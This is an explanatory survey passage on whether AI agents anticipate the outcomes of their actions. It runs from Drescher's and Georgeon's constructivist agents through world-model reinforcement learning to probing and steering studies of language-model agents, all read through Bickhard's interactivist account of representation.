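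Sometimes no available signal predicts whether an action will succeed. Reaching left, for example, may work until somebody moves a toy that the program can't see. Drescher's mechanism then creates a new item for whatever condition makes the reach succeed. It switches the item on after a successful reach and off after a failed one, and other schemas can use the item in their context. This is very close to Bickhard's implicit definition, since the item picks out "whatever would make this reach end in contact" without describing it. Corbacho reports that the mechanism reproduced several early steps in an infant's discovery that objects persist.

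*A rhythm recognition computer program to advocate interactivist perception* (Buisson, 2004) applies Bickhard's theory directly. A user taps a rhythm on a keyboard, and the program runs internal processes meant to keep pace by anticipating the next tap. It doesn't record the taps and compare them with stored patterns. It starts with simple rhythms, such as four equal notes, and builds more complicated ones from those that succeed. Buisson argues that these processes represent the rhythms. They can be wrong about when the next tap will come, but they anticipate what the user will do, not the result of anything the program does to the keyboard. *Anticipative coordinated cognitive processes for interactivist and Piagetian theories* presents a later program that adds a method for reaching goals, which also relies on prediction.

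### A program that stores pairs of interactions

Olivier Georgeon of the University of Lyon built agents that choose by what they expect to happen next. Their basic unit is an interaction, meaning an action together with its result. The IDEAL Course's *Algorithm for learning regularities of interaction* sets out a small program on this plan. The agent can be pictured as pressing button 1 or button 2 and getting a good result, worth 1, or a bad one, worth −1. Its environment gives a good result whenever the agent presses a different button from last time, but the agent has no information about this rule. On each turn, it does the following:

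1. It recalls every stored pair that begins with the interaction that has just happened. The other interaction in each pair becomes an anticipation.
2. It ranks these anticipations by value. If the best one isn't negative, it presses that button, and otherwise it presses the other one.
3. It receives the result.
4. It stores a new pair, consisting of the previous interaction and this one, unless it already has that pair.

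The IDEAL Course's *Behavioral analysis of a rudimentary constructivist agent* gives the results of the first six turns, numbered from 0. The last row of this table shows one more turn, worked out from the same rules.

| Turn | Previous interaction | Anticipation | Button pressed | Result | New pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 1 | good | none |
| 1 | 1, good | none | 1 | bad | 1 good, then 1 bad |
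| 2 | 1, bad | none | 1 | bad | 1 bad, then 1 bad |
| 3 | 1, bad | 1 will be bad | 2 | good | 1 bad, then 2 good |
| 4 | 2, good | none | 1 | good | 2 good, then 1 good |
| 5 | 1, good | 1 will be bad | 2 | good | 1 good, then 2 good |
| 6 | 2, good | 1 will be good | 1 | good | none |

From turn 3 onwards, every result is good. At first the agent only avoids what it expects to be bad, and it presses button 2 on turns 3 and 5 without anticipating any result from it. On turn 6 it chooses a button because it anticipates a good result. Its anticipations depend on what has just happened, and they determine what it does.

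The program handles errors less well. After each turn it sets a label to "pleased" or "pained" according to whether the result was good, regardless of whether the agent anticipated it. Suppose the rule changes after turn 6, so that button 1 always gives a bad result and button 2 a good one. After a good result from button 2, the agent still recalls that button 1 was good at this point, so it presses button 1 and gets a bad result. It stores the new pair but keeps the old one, which has a higher value and so ranks first again next time. The agent therefore repeats the mistake every second turn indefinitely.

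A slightly longer version of the program counts how often each pair has occurred and multiplies the count by the value. If button 1 had been good ten times after button 2, the agent would have to fail eleven times before it stopped pressing button 1 there, because the total has to fall below zero. Failures now change what the agent does, though it never marks any particular press as a mistake.

### Touching before moving

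In Georgeon and Sakellariou's *Designing Environment-Agnostic Agents*, a related agent moves around a grid with walls. It can try to move forward, turn left or right, or touch the square ahead or to either side. Each of these six actions returns one bit, so there are twelve possible interactions. Moving forward is worth 10 and bumping into a wall −10. Touching a wall is worth 0 and touching an empty square −1.

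The agent learned to touch the square ahead before moving, and not to move if it felt a wall. At a corner, it touched the wall on its left, the wall ahead and the empty square on its right, then turned right and moved forward. The result of a touch indicates whether another interaction would go well, as the result of prodding the coil did for the walker. The program doesn't label touching as perception and moving as action, so the experiment supports Bickhard's view that a system can use any interaction to perceive.

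*Investigating Enactive Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Hadfi, 2018) describes an agent that may intend to move forward but bump into a wall instead. The paper defines success as a match between the intended interaction and the one that occurs, and failure as a mismatch. Anyone analysing the agent can make this comparison, but the agent's learning procedure doesn't use it. The agent stores the interaction that occurred, whether or not it was the intended one.

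Hadfi compared such an agent with one that used Q-learning, a standard method that learns how valuable each action is in each place without predicting where it leads. Both agents collected food in a small maze. Hadfi's agent scored between 50 and 60 with very short foresight, compared with about 20 for the Q-learning agent, but its score fell as Hadfi allowed it to use longer sequences of interactions. Hadfi's agent received 10 for every step forward and nothing for food, so it collected food only when it walked over some by chance. The result therefore shows that the agent learned to keep moving, but not that it learned to look for food.

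Georgeon and Sakellariou also tested an agent that sees targets in an open space. It learned to walk past a target until it lost sight of it, make a U-turn and line itself up with the target. But it gave up on any target that went out of sight behind a wall. It therefore lacked a child's understanding that a block in a closed toy box is still there. *Inferring Actions and Observations from Interactions* describes an agent that learns to sort things by the interactions they allow, which is a step towards representing objects.

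### Choosing between predicted futures

Drescher and Georgeon worked with small sets of distinct signals. Model-based reinforcement learning extends the same idea to camera images and long sequences of actions. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect as much reward as possible, a reward being a number such as points in a game. In the model-based kind, the agent also learns a function $f$ that predicts the next state and reward from the present state $s_t$ and an action $a_t$:

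$$(\hat s_{t+1}, \hat r_{t+1}) = f(s_t, a_t).$$

This function is a world model. By feeding each predicted state back into $f$, the agent can predict the consequences of a whole sequence of actions. It can then score the sequence by

$$\hat r_{t+1} + \gamma\,\hat r_{t+2} + \gamma^2\,\hat r_{t+3} + \dots,$$

where $\gamma$ is slightly below one and makes distant rewards count for less. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step counts as 8.1, so the agent would prefer it to an immediate reward of 6. Each candidate sequence and its predicted result form an indication, and the agent selects among them as the frog selects among its flies.

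Richard Sutton's Dyna, from 1990, is the classic early design. It combined real experience, model learning, planning and acting in a single loop, as Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) explains. DeepMind's MuZero, published in 2020, learned chess, Go, shogi and 57 Atari games without being given their rules. Before each move, it searches possible continuations using a learned model.

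Dreamer, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, uses its model to train a separate network, the policy, which practises choosing actions in sequences the model predicts. When Dreamer acts, the policy picks an action directly from the current state without comparing possible futures. A version published in 2025 handled more than 150 tasks with a single set of settings and was the first program to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft without human examples. Later that year, Dreamer 4 learned only from recorded play and obtained diamonds, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

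Joint-embedding models predict a learned summary of the next image instead of the image itself. Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, was trained on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot video. It could then use robot arms to pick up and put down objects in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. The model selects movements whose predicted result is closest to a summary of a picture of the goal. Bickhard would distinguish the two stages of training, because he says, in a passage that Stojanov and colleagues quote, that passive systems that only receive inputs cannot represent in his sense. After the video training, V-JEPA 2 could predict what would happen next, but it could predict the results of its own actions only after training on the robot data.

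The current image doesn't always show what an action will do. In *Scaling to Adapt*, Yan, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained joint-embedding models on two simulated environments in which hidden rules can change, so that a command to move up may move the agent sideways. They then gave each trained model up to 256 records of what random actions had done in a new environment, without changing the model's weights. The records improved predictions, especially for models trained with more computation. From the smallest to the largest amount of training computation, the accuracy gain from 256 records grew by 34.5 percentage points in one environment and 75.7 in the other. The improvement depended on keeping each action paired with its own outcome. Such a model can make different predictions for two settings that look identical, because it also uses the outcomes of earlier interactions.

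Better prediction did not always lead to better action. In the environment with the smaller gain, the models with the most computation had lower training error but reached fewer goals. Yan and colleagues traced part of the problem to how the planner interpreted predicted summaries and measured their distance from the goal. Similarly, a frog with true indications may still choose the wrong one.

### Image, summary or reward

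These designs differ in what the model is trained to get right. Let $o_{t+1}$ be the next observation, $E$ the network that turns an observation into an internal summary, and $\hat z_{t+1}$ the predicted summary.

| Training target | What has to match | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The observation | an image decoded from $\hat z_{t+1}$, and $o_{t+1}$ | most versions of Dreamer, which also predict reward |
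| A learned summary | $\hat z_{t+1}$ and $E(o_{t+1})$ | V-JEPA 2 |
| Reward, value and policy | predicted and actual rewards, estimates of later reward, and the moves that search favours | MuZero |

Suppose the crow with the eight kinds of shell had to learn a model, and the shells also had stripes. A model trained to reconstruct images would have to predict the stripes and the way the fragments scatter, though neither affects whether the crow eats. A model trained to predict a summary can leave out the scatter, which is hard to predict. It may well keep the stripes, which are easy to predict because dropping a shell doesn't change them. Training a model to predict summaries also requires a safeguard against an empty solution, in which $E$ gives every image the same summary and every prediction is therefore perfect.

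A model trained like MuZero does not need to keep either detail. If only eating brings reward, it can treat all shells that would never lead to a meal alike, however different they look. It needs only the distinctions that affect the results of the crow's actions, which is how Bickhard says an indication gets its content. MuZero's target therefore comes closest of the three to content fixed by outcomes rather than resemblance.

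A model that predicts rewards fits Bickhard's account only with a qualification, because his outcomes are richer than rewards. A frog that anticipates swallowing anticipates a particular state of its own, whereas a reward of 1 could come from swallowing a fly or from landing on a worm after missing the fly. If a model predicts only the reward, either event would make its prediction correct. A joint-embedding model is closer to Bickhard's account because it predicts the state its own encoder will be in after the action. EfficientZero, a later variant of MuZero, predicts rewards and also trains its predicted state to match the encoded next observation.

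The Shanghai roadmap agrees that exact pixels shouldn't be the ultimate aim, but defends reconstruction as a way to see what information a summary has lost. Although Dreamer is trained on images, its policy works from the compact internal state, and Dreamer doesn't need to produce an image to act. What the state indicates depends on how the policy uses it, so training on images doesn't make resemblance its content. The training target affects which distinctions are available, but doesn't determine what they mean to the system.

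*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that a world model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. One objection is that the purpose comes from the designers. MuZero's designers choose the reward, and so decide which differences the model has to keep. Designers also set the value of each interaction for Georgeon and Sakellariou's agents. Georgeon and Sakellariou note that an agent with positive values for turning would learn to spin on the spot.

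Georgeon and Sakellariou compare these values with the tendencies that evolution gives an animal. The comparison answers part of the objection, because a frog doesn't choose to be hungry either. The architectural reading requires only that the robot's predictions can be wrong, and they can be even when designers choose the values. For example, a robot that predicts a reward of 10 for moving forward is wrong if there is a wall in the way.

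On the self-maintenance reading, the comparison between MuZero and the frog fails mainly because points in an Atari game do nothing to keep MuZero running, whereas hunger leads the frog to food that keeps it alive. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveys attempts to rely less on outside standards. One approach is to reward an agent for improvements in its own predictions, but a person still writes the formula for that reward. The paper concludes that nobody has yet built an agent whose norms arise from its own organisation.

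### World models recovered from choices

MuZero and Dreamer have separate components that predict. Other agents are trained only to act well, and it is less clear whether they predict anything. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent competent over a wide enough range of goals must in a sense contain a world model, whatever its design.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent observes the state fully, can get from any state to any other, and faces probabilities that don't change over time. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. Its choices must also contain no randomness.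 If $P$ is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, somebody who sees only the agent's choices can then work out an estimate $\hat P$ with

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

When an event has a probability of 0.5, with $n = 51$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the estimate is off by at most about 0.11. With $n = 5{,}001$, the limit falls to about 0.011. The limit is larger relative to the probability when events are rare. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the limit at $n = 51$ is 0.021, about twice the probability, so the agent may know almost nothing about how likely the event is.

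The proof uses the agent's choices between bets. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 70% of tries, and an experimenter lets it choose between two goals. One is to press a left button and then have the door open at most $k$ times in 50 tries. The other is to press a right button and then have it open more than $k$ times. The right button gives the better chance for $k = 34$, and the left one does for $k = 35$. A perfect agent would therefore switch buttons at $k = 35$, which gives an estimate of 35 out of 50, or 70%. A less than perfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, so the estimate has a margin of error.

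Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents violated the theorem's competence assumption because they failed completely at some goals. The average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ was the length of the goals the agents could handle well on average.

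Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to environments that agents can't fully observe and to agents that choose partly at random, for which the proof needs $\delta$ to be below one half. The requirement of broad competence is harder to drop. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) points out that a policy that is best for only one reward doesn't contain full information about its environment. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that where an agent lacks the required competence, a false model can also account for its choices.

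### Whether the agent uses the model

Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem proves only that a policy encodes a recoverable model, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. *Math for AI safety* (2026) likewise notes that an earlier theorem on causal models doesn't establish whether the model is represented inside the agent at all.

Suppose there are 20 states and 5 actions, which gives 2,000 probabilities to recover. If the experimenter offers 50 bets for each probability, the method needs only the agent's first move in each of 100,000 bets. Those moves could be stored in a table, and an outsider could extract the model from it, even though the table would only pair each bet with a button and would not mark any outcome as expected. It would work like the frog that has a fixed action for every combination of circumstances, but with more entries.

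A defender of the theorem can reply that no real agent works like this. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with $n$, so an agent that handles them all could hardly store a separate answer for each. It would have to compute its answers from something more compact, and a model of the environment is a natural candidate. This makes an internal model likely in very general agents, but the theorem doesn't prove that they have one.

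Representation in Bickhard's sense also does not require a recoverable model. Richens and colleagues also proved that nobody can recover a model from the choices of an agent that is competent only at goals it can achieve with its next action. Such an agent might still predict the result of each action, choose by comparing the predictions, and discover that one was wrong. The frog flicking its tongue at a fly is an example of this kind of short-range interaction.

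The theorem also concerns knowledge, while an indication must be capable of being false. The method recovers the environment's true probabilities, within its margin of error, because the agent succeeds in that environment. Richens and colleagues show that it can recover an agent's own, possibly mistaken, model if the agent acts consistently with that model, but this result assumes that the agent has one.

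A better test is to change the agent's internal states. If changing a state from "the door will open" to "the door will jam" makes a robot take another route, the robot was using that state to choose its route. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they alter a network's internal record of a game board and check whether its moves change accordingly. Richens and colleagues warn that using such consistency to prove that an agent has a world model risks circularity, because it assumes that the agent would respond sensibly to the change. This is less of a problem for interactivists, because they want to know whether the state affects which action the agent selects. The test is easy to run in MuZero because its search uses the model's predictions directly.

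### Failure while the system is running

The designs do well on conditional indications and on selection, but they differ in what happens when a prediction fails.

| Design | Anticipations depend on the situation | Anticipated outcomes guide choice | Failure registers while running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drescher's schema mechanism | yes | yes | yes, in the reliability of schemas and in the items it creates |
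| Buisson's rhythm program | yes | no choice of outward action | partly, in which rhythms it builds on |
| Pair-storing agent without counts | yes | yes | no |
| Pair-storing agent with counts | yes | yes | yes, as a tally |
| Dreamer | yes | during practice on predicted sequences | only while it is still learning |
| MuZero | yes | yes, through search | no |
| Yan and colleagues' planner | yes | yes | no |
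| Any agent that satisfies the theorem | not settled | not settled | not settled |

MuZero and Yan and colleagues' planner both handle unexpected outcomes by replanning. The latter carries out one action, takes in the new image and plans again. If the action has moved the agent sideways instead of up, the next plan starts from the agent's actual position. This corrects the agent's course, but the planner doesn't detect its error because it doesn't compare the new image with its prediction. Its records of earlier actions stay fixed throughout each task, so it will predict wrongly again if the same situation comes up. A training loss measures a model's errors during training, but it doesn't detect these later errors because it isn't used once the system has stopped learning.

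Closing the gap would require few new components. The planner's predicted summary and the summary of the image that arrives are in the same format, so a program could subtract one from the other. It could also add the latest action and its outcome to the records, which these models have already learned to use. The agent would then anticipate a result, detect its error and predict differently next time, without any change to its weights.

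*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 400 works, including video generators and simulations built from language models. It separates models that predict a single step from those that simulate longer sequences, and places at the highest level systems that revise their own model when its predictions keep failing and planning again doesn't help. The survey finds this ability only in scattered forms, such as in programs that carry out scientific experiments. Drescher's mechanism had a small version of it in 1991, since it could respond to repeated failure by creating an item that its original vocabulary lacked.

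## Whether language-model agents anticipate the results of their actions

Unlike MuZero, a language-model agent usually has no component built to predict what will follow its actions. The same network writes the commands and reads their results, so it is harder to establish whether the agent anticipates results at all and, if it does, where in the system this happens.

### Creating a folder

Suppose a directory contains one file, `notes.txt`, and a user asks an agent to add a folder called `reports`. The language model writes the command `mkdir reports`. The surrounding program runs it and adds any output to the model's text. There is none here, because `mkdir` normally prints a message only when it fails. The model then writes `ls`, which lists the directory, and the program adds the output, `notes.txt` and `reports`. The model tells the user that the folder is ready.

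An agent could do all this without anticipating the listing. It might write `mkdir` only because that command usually followed such requests in its training data, as a bacterium tumbles when sugar runs low. Anticipation in Bickhard's sense requires a state that indicates an outcome of the command and helps select the command. Such a state could be in any of four places.

| Where the anticipation could be | In the folder example | When it would exist |
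|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the result's text | the model finds `reports` a likely word at that point in the listing | normally only once the result has arrived |
| A written prediction | the model writes that the listing will include `reports` | before the command, if the model writes one |
| A separate simulator | another program or model returns the listing the command would produce | before the command, if the agent consults it |
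| Internal activity | some pattern in the network carries information about the coming listing | before the command, if there is such a pattern |

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after assigning a probability to every possible next token. It can also assign probabilities to text that the program supplied, so researchers can check what probability it gave `reports` when that name appeared in the listing. A high probability shows that the model could have predicted the folder, but not that the prediction had any part in the choice of `mkdir`, because the model reads the listing only after both commands have run, and the usual loop ignores these probabilities.

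The other three kinds of prediction can exist before the agent acts but may have no effect on what it does. As with the robot that expects a door to open, the test is to change the prediction and see whether the agent's choice changes. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) applies a similar standard. It counts a language model as having a world model only if researchers can recover a property of the world from the model's internal activity and that activity also affects the model's predictions. Bickhard's theory also requires an effect on the choice of action.

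### What the agent will do next

Several studies show that agents' internal activity contains a good deal of information before they act, but mostly about their own next step. Researchers usually extract it with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a label from a network's activity. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, tested whether a probe could predict if a task needs a tool. They had six models answer arithmetic, factual and step-by-step tasks without tools, and counted a task as needing a tool if the model got it wrong. They trained the probe on 900 tasks and tested it on 2,250 others, where its AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen task that needs a tool above one that doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5.

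The models often failed to act on this signal. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks. Sun and colleagues then used the probe to choose an opening sentence for each reply, such as one saying that the model could solve the task directly. Tool calls fell by 38%, while accuracy fell by only 1.7%. The signal is a kind of forecast, since it concerns whether an unaided answer would be wrong, but a model could have it without anticipating what a calculator would return.

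*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes of a model's internal activity, applied before the model had written any reasoning, could predict whether it would call a tool. AUROC was above 0.9 for two models on two benchmarks. Adding or subtracting the average difference in activity between cases with and without a call reversed the decision in up to 79% of test cases, while a direction taken from an unrelated task reversed none. The signal therefore affects the choice, but it need not include a prediction of the outcome. When a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume, the unaltered model explained that it couldn't play songs. The altered model set the volume to 100 without predicting in its reasoning that music would start.

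In *SPORK*, Bai, Lv and colleagues (2026) wanted to start slow tools while the model was still reasoning. They started a copy of Qwen3-32B just after it had begun to reason and forced the copy to begin a tool call immediately. The copy named the tool that the original would eventually call in 74.6% to 99.6% of cases, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, the arguments matched exactly in 7.6% of cases when the copy branched off at the start of the reasoning, and in 97.5% when it branched off at the end. In the folder example, such a copy might show early on that the agent will run a command, but not what it will call the folder, and it would show nothing about the listing.

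Probes can also predict moves further ahead. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that one probe correctly predicted GPT-OSS-20B's next move in a grid 66% of the time. Another predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. These probes predict moves rather than their results, although in a simple grid the moves largely determine where the agent ends up.

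In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained a probe to rate an agent's next tool call as low, medium or high risk. They assigned the labels using keywords for kinds of action, so looking something up was mostly labelled low risk and sending a message out was labelled high. The probe could therefore succeed by recognising the kind of call, without any information about what the call would lead to on that occasion. They also tested the effect of removing the most informative features, but acknowledge that this showed how the probe worked, not how the model decided.

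### How an action will turn out

Other probes predict success or failure. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that a model's activity before it writes anything predicts whether it will solve a mathematics or programming problem. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) applied the idea to agents' whole runs. In a crafting game, a probe of two models' activity after one round predicted which runs would fail, scoring 0.86 and 0.81 on the same scale as AUROC. For another model in a simulated web shop, early scores were near chance.

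Such a probe may only be detecting that a task is hard. A teacher who knows that an exam is difficult can predict that many students will fail it without knowing what any of them will write. To control for this, *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) tests probes on tasks that were not used in training and compares them with predictions based only on the length of the run. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) studies single actions, using probes on the model's activity at the end of a written tool call to detect whether the call is correct. But a correct call can still fail, as when `mkdir reports` is the right command but produces an error because the disk is full.

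*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about outcomes. In one task, an agent had to reach a goal on a five-by-five grid. At each step it saw only the four neighbouring squares, though its text also recorded what it had seen before. For every possible move, the researchers calculated the agent's resulting distance from the goal, treating unexplored squares as free. A probe trained on these distances could usually pick the best move from the model's activity, even when a known obstacle meant that the square nearest the goal in a straight line was the wrong choice.

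The agents often chose a different move. Depending on the model, the probe was right and the agent wrong in 34% to 58% of decisions, while the reverse happened in less than 2%. In a simulated web shop, the researchers estimated the value of clicking on a product by letting the model continue 40 times from that click and averaging the final rewards. The probe was right and the agent wrong in 40% to 44% of these comparisons, and the reverse happened in 8% to 13%.

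Luo and colleagues then altered the activity to test whether the models' choices would change. Shifting it in the direction the probe used had little or inconsistent effect. They also measured how activity changes when the values of the options change, for example when a square on the map is blocked instead of free, and applied that change artificially. This second edit shifted the models' preferences more reliably, mainly in the later layers of the network. When the probe chose the better action and this second edit pushed the model towards it, Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal on 30% of maps instead of 14%.

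These experiments show that activity connected with an action's prospects can influence the choice of action. They don't show that it normally does, because an outside program chose the action and applied the edit. In the grid, the edit might also have worked by changing what the model registered about the current map. And a value, like the reward that MuZero predicts, contains little information about the outcome. An agent could have a state that ranks `mkdir reports` above other commands but no state that distinguishes a listing with the folder from an error message.

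Agents also fail to use information they can report when asked. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied a model that had to fetch a key and open a door in a small maze. They describe three failures in which the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked but still chose to move that way. The researchers asked for these reports in separate runs, so the information may not have been active when the model made its choice.

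*Bellman Language Models* (2026) compares a language model's predictions with its choices in a simulated coding job with 46 possible states. The model estimated how likely each outcome of each move was. An ordinary planning algorithm using those estimates averaged 29.94 minutes per task, the same as with the true probabilities. When the language model chose the moves itself, it averaged 32.96 minutes if it answered quickly and 32.21 if it first reasoned about what each move would reveal. Its estimates were good enough for the algorithm to plan as well as it could, but the model did not make full use of them when choosing moves. Because a language model also wrote the simulated job, the result may not carry over to real programming.

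### Reasoning about locked files

Written reasoning has a stronger effect on choice than most edits to internal activity. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested agents in a small file system where the task was to archive every unlocked log file without touching a locked one. From time to time, a background event switched a file's lock. The agent learned which file had changed but had to work out from the history whether it was now locked. Qwen3-8B tried to move or delete a locked file in 22.8% of attempts without reasoning, and in between 1.4% and 2.3% when it reasoned before each command.

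The benefit depended on the content of the reasoning. Replacing it with an equal length of dots or with an accurate table of the locks did not give the same benefit. When the researchers swapped in reasoning written for a history in which one lock had a different value, the agent acted on that reasoning even though its own history contradicted it. Okcu and colleagues likewise found that an agent's choice followed reasoning transplanted from another decision, while their edits to the agent's activity gave only limited control.

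This is good causal evidence, but it concerns the present state of the files. "The file is unlocked" describes a condition on which the result of a move depends, not the result itself, so the agent has put into words something that Bickhard's crow would only presuppose. An agent could combine this condition with the rule about locks to predict the result of a move, but it could also follow a rule such as "move unlocked files" without predicting anything.

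There is therefore little causal evidence that agents use internal predictions of particular results. None of these experiments found a state that carries information about one coming result, changed it to indicate another, and checked whether the agent chose differently. In the folder example, researchers would have to find activity that distinguishes a successful `mkdir` from a "permission denied" message before the command runs. They could then change that activity from one pattern to the other and see whether the agent picks a different directory. Because researchers need access to a model's internal activity, the experiments also used fairly small open models, and the leading agents may differ.

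### Training on what comes back

Developers can also train a model to predict results. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) calls its version implicit world modelling, because the agent's own network learns to predict and no separate simulator is necessary. As *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) describes the method, the model learns to produce the environment's next observation from the interaction so far and a candidate action. If $o_t$ is everything the agent has to go on at step $t$ and $a_t$ is its action, training reduces

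$$-\log p(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t),$$

which is small when the model finds the actual result likely. A training example could contain the request for a folder and the two commands, and the model would have to supply the listing.

The effect on later performance varies. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with training on targets the agent helps define. Before acting, the agent lists what it believes about the environment and what it would need to find out. Another model then writes corrections and answers from records of earlier actions, and the agent trains on those. The table gives success rates in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and in the web shop, after all the agents had also had imitation and reinforcement learning.

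| Preparatory training | ALFWorld, 1.5B model | ALFWorld, 7B model | Web shop, 1.5B model | Web shop, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 84.6% | 59.4% | 70.6% |
| Predicting the next observation | 76.8% | 86.7% | 67.2% | 73.2% |
| Answering the agent's own questions | 83.1% | 90.1% | 73.4% | 76.6% |

Predicting observations helped in all four cases. Without the reinforcement learning, however, it reduced the smaller model's success rate in ALFWorld from 12.0% to 3.1%, while training on the agent's own questions raised the rate to 24.7%. Cai and colleagues argue that the next observation contains whatever the environment happens to reveal, which may not include what the agent needs for its decision.

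These gains don't show that predictions guide the agent's choices. The trained agent doesn't have to predict anything when it acts, and the training may have helped by making the model familiar with the environment's rules and wording. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text world models, distinguishes projects that use prediction only as preliminary training, whose effects remain in the network's weights, from projects that have the agent write out predictions as a step in selecting an action.

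Code World Model, an open language model for programming from 2025, also learned prediction during training. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) cites it as an example of a system that can predict what a program will do before committing to an answer. Programs are a good place to look for anticipation because a predicted output is easy to compare with the real one. But a model that predicts outputs well may still write its code without using those predictions, just as the model in the coding simulation estimated probabilities better than it chose moves.

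### Writing the prediction down first

If an agent writes its prediction before it chooses, the prediction is at least available in time. It may still be empty. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, found that agents trained late in development on examples of looking ahead learned the form without the skill. They wrote plausible accounts of the future that had little to do with what followed. The researchers got better results on search and mathematics by introducing prediction earlier in training and then rewarding its accuracy. Part of the reward depends on the agent's stated confidence $q$ that its plan will succeed:

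$$R = I - (q - I)^2,$$

where $I$ is 1 if the plan succeeds and 0 if it fails. An agent that states a confidence of 0.8 scores 0.96 after a success and −0.64 after a failure. The stated confidence also serves as a reward for the action that accompanies it, so predictions shape the agent's choices during training. Once training is over, the agent writes its prediction before its action, but that order alone doesn't show that the action depends on it.

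The same doubt applies to Li, Ran and colleagues' *WMLLM* (2026), an agent that designs molecules and writes down the scores it expects before submitting each one for evaluation. Its reward combines the molecule's actual score with the accuracy of the prediction. Within a limit of 3,000 evaluations, its best molecules averaged 4.39, compared with 4.21 for the strongest rival, though results varied enough between runs for the two to overlap. The agent makes each prediction about a molecule it has already proposed, and it doesn't have to drop one that it expects to score poorly. Training on the prediction errors may well improve later proposals, but that would not show that the agent uses its predictions to choose between molecules.

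In Liu, Wang and colleagues' *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026), the agent decides how many steps to look ahead, a second language model trained on the environment predicts the results, and the agent reviews these predictions before it acts. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate in ALFWorld to 35.7% without further training of the agent, compared with 17.1% for a standard method that alternates reasoning and action. This suggests that the predictions guide the agent's choice, but some of the gain might have come from the extra round of reflection.

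Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of predictions in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*. They gave the same agent no predictions, noisy ones or perfect ones, and measured how often it chose the same action as a teacher. The agent matched the teacher less often with noisy predictions than with none, and more often with perfect ones. Since the effect depended on the content of the predictions, the agent must have been using that content to choose.

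Their full system, WorldEvolver, has the agent draft an action, asks a language model to predict the result, and then lets the agent revise the draft. To filter out bad predictions, it averages the log probabilities of the $n$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$ in the predicted text and converts the average back into a number between 0 and 1:

$$q = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i)\Big).$$

If a predicted message has four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, its confidence is about 0.73. The agent sees the prediction only if its confidence is above a set threshold. This filter can't remove every error, because a model can be confident in a wrong prediction. But an agent that drafts `mkdir reports`, reads the prediction "permission denied" and picks another directory has chosen between actions by their expected outcomes. The prediction about the abandoned command is still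 true or false, just as the frog's indication about a worm is true or false even if the frog never tries to catch it.

### Agents that can consult a simulator

Giving an agent accurate predictions doesn't ensure that it uses them well. Qian and colleagues let nine models try out actions in a simulator before acting in games, navigation and robot tasks. For these tasks, the simulator was a copy of the real environment, so any poor results came from how the agents used it. The share of tasks in which a model used it at least once ranged from 7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to almost 100% for Llama-4-Maverick. For questions about images, where the simulator was a video generator, five of the nine models used it less than 1% of the time.

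Access to the simulator lowered average success in the agent tasks for six models, left one unchanged and raised two slightly. Llama-4-Maverick, which used the simulator most, fell from 35% to 27%. Making agents simulate before every action reduced average performance further. Some agents got stuck in loops or kept revising their plans, and others misinterpreted the simulator's output. Models that called the simulator more often also tended to fail more, although harder tasks may have caused both. GPT-5 improved from 77% to 89% in a game about crossing a frozen lake. The simulations clearly affected what some agents did, but many agents could not reliably use a predicted result to make a better choice. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

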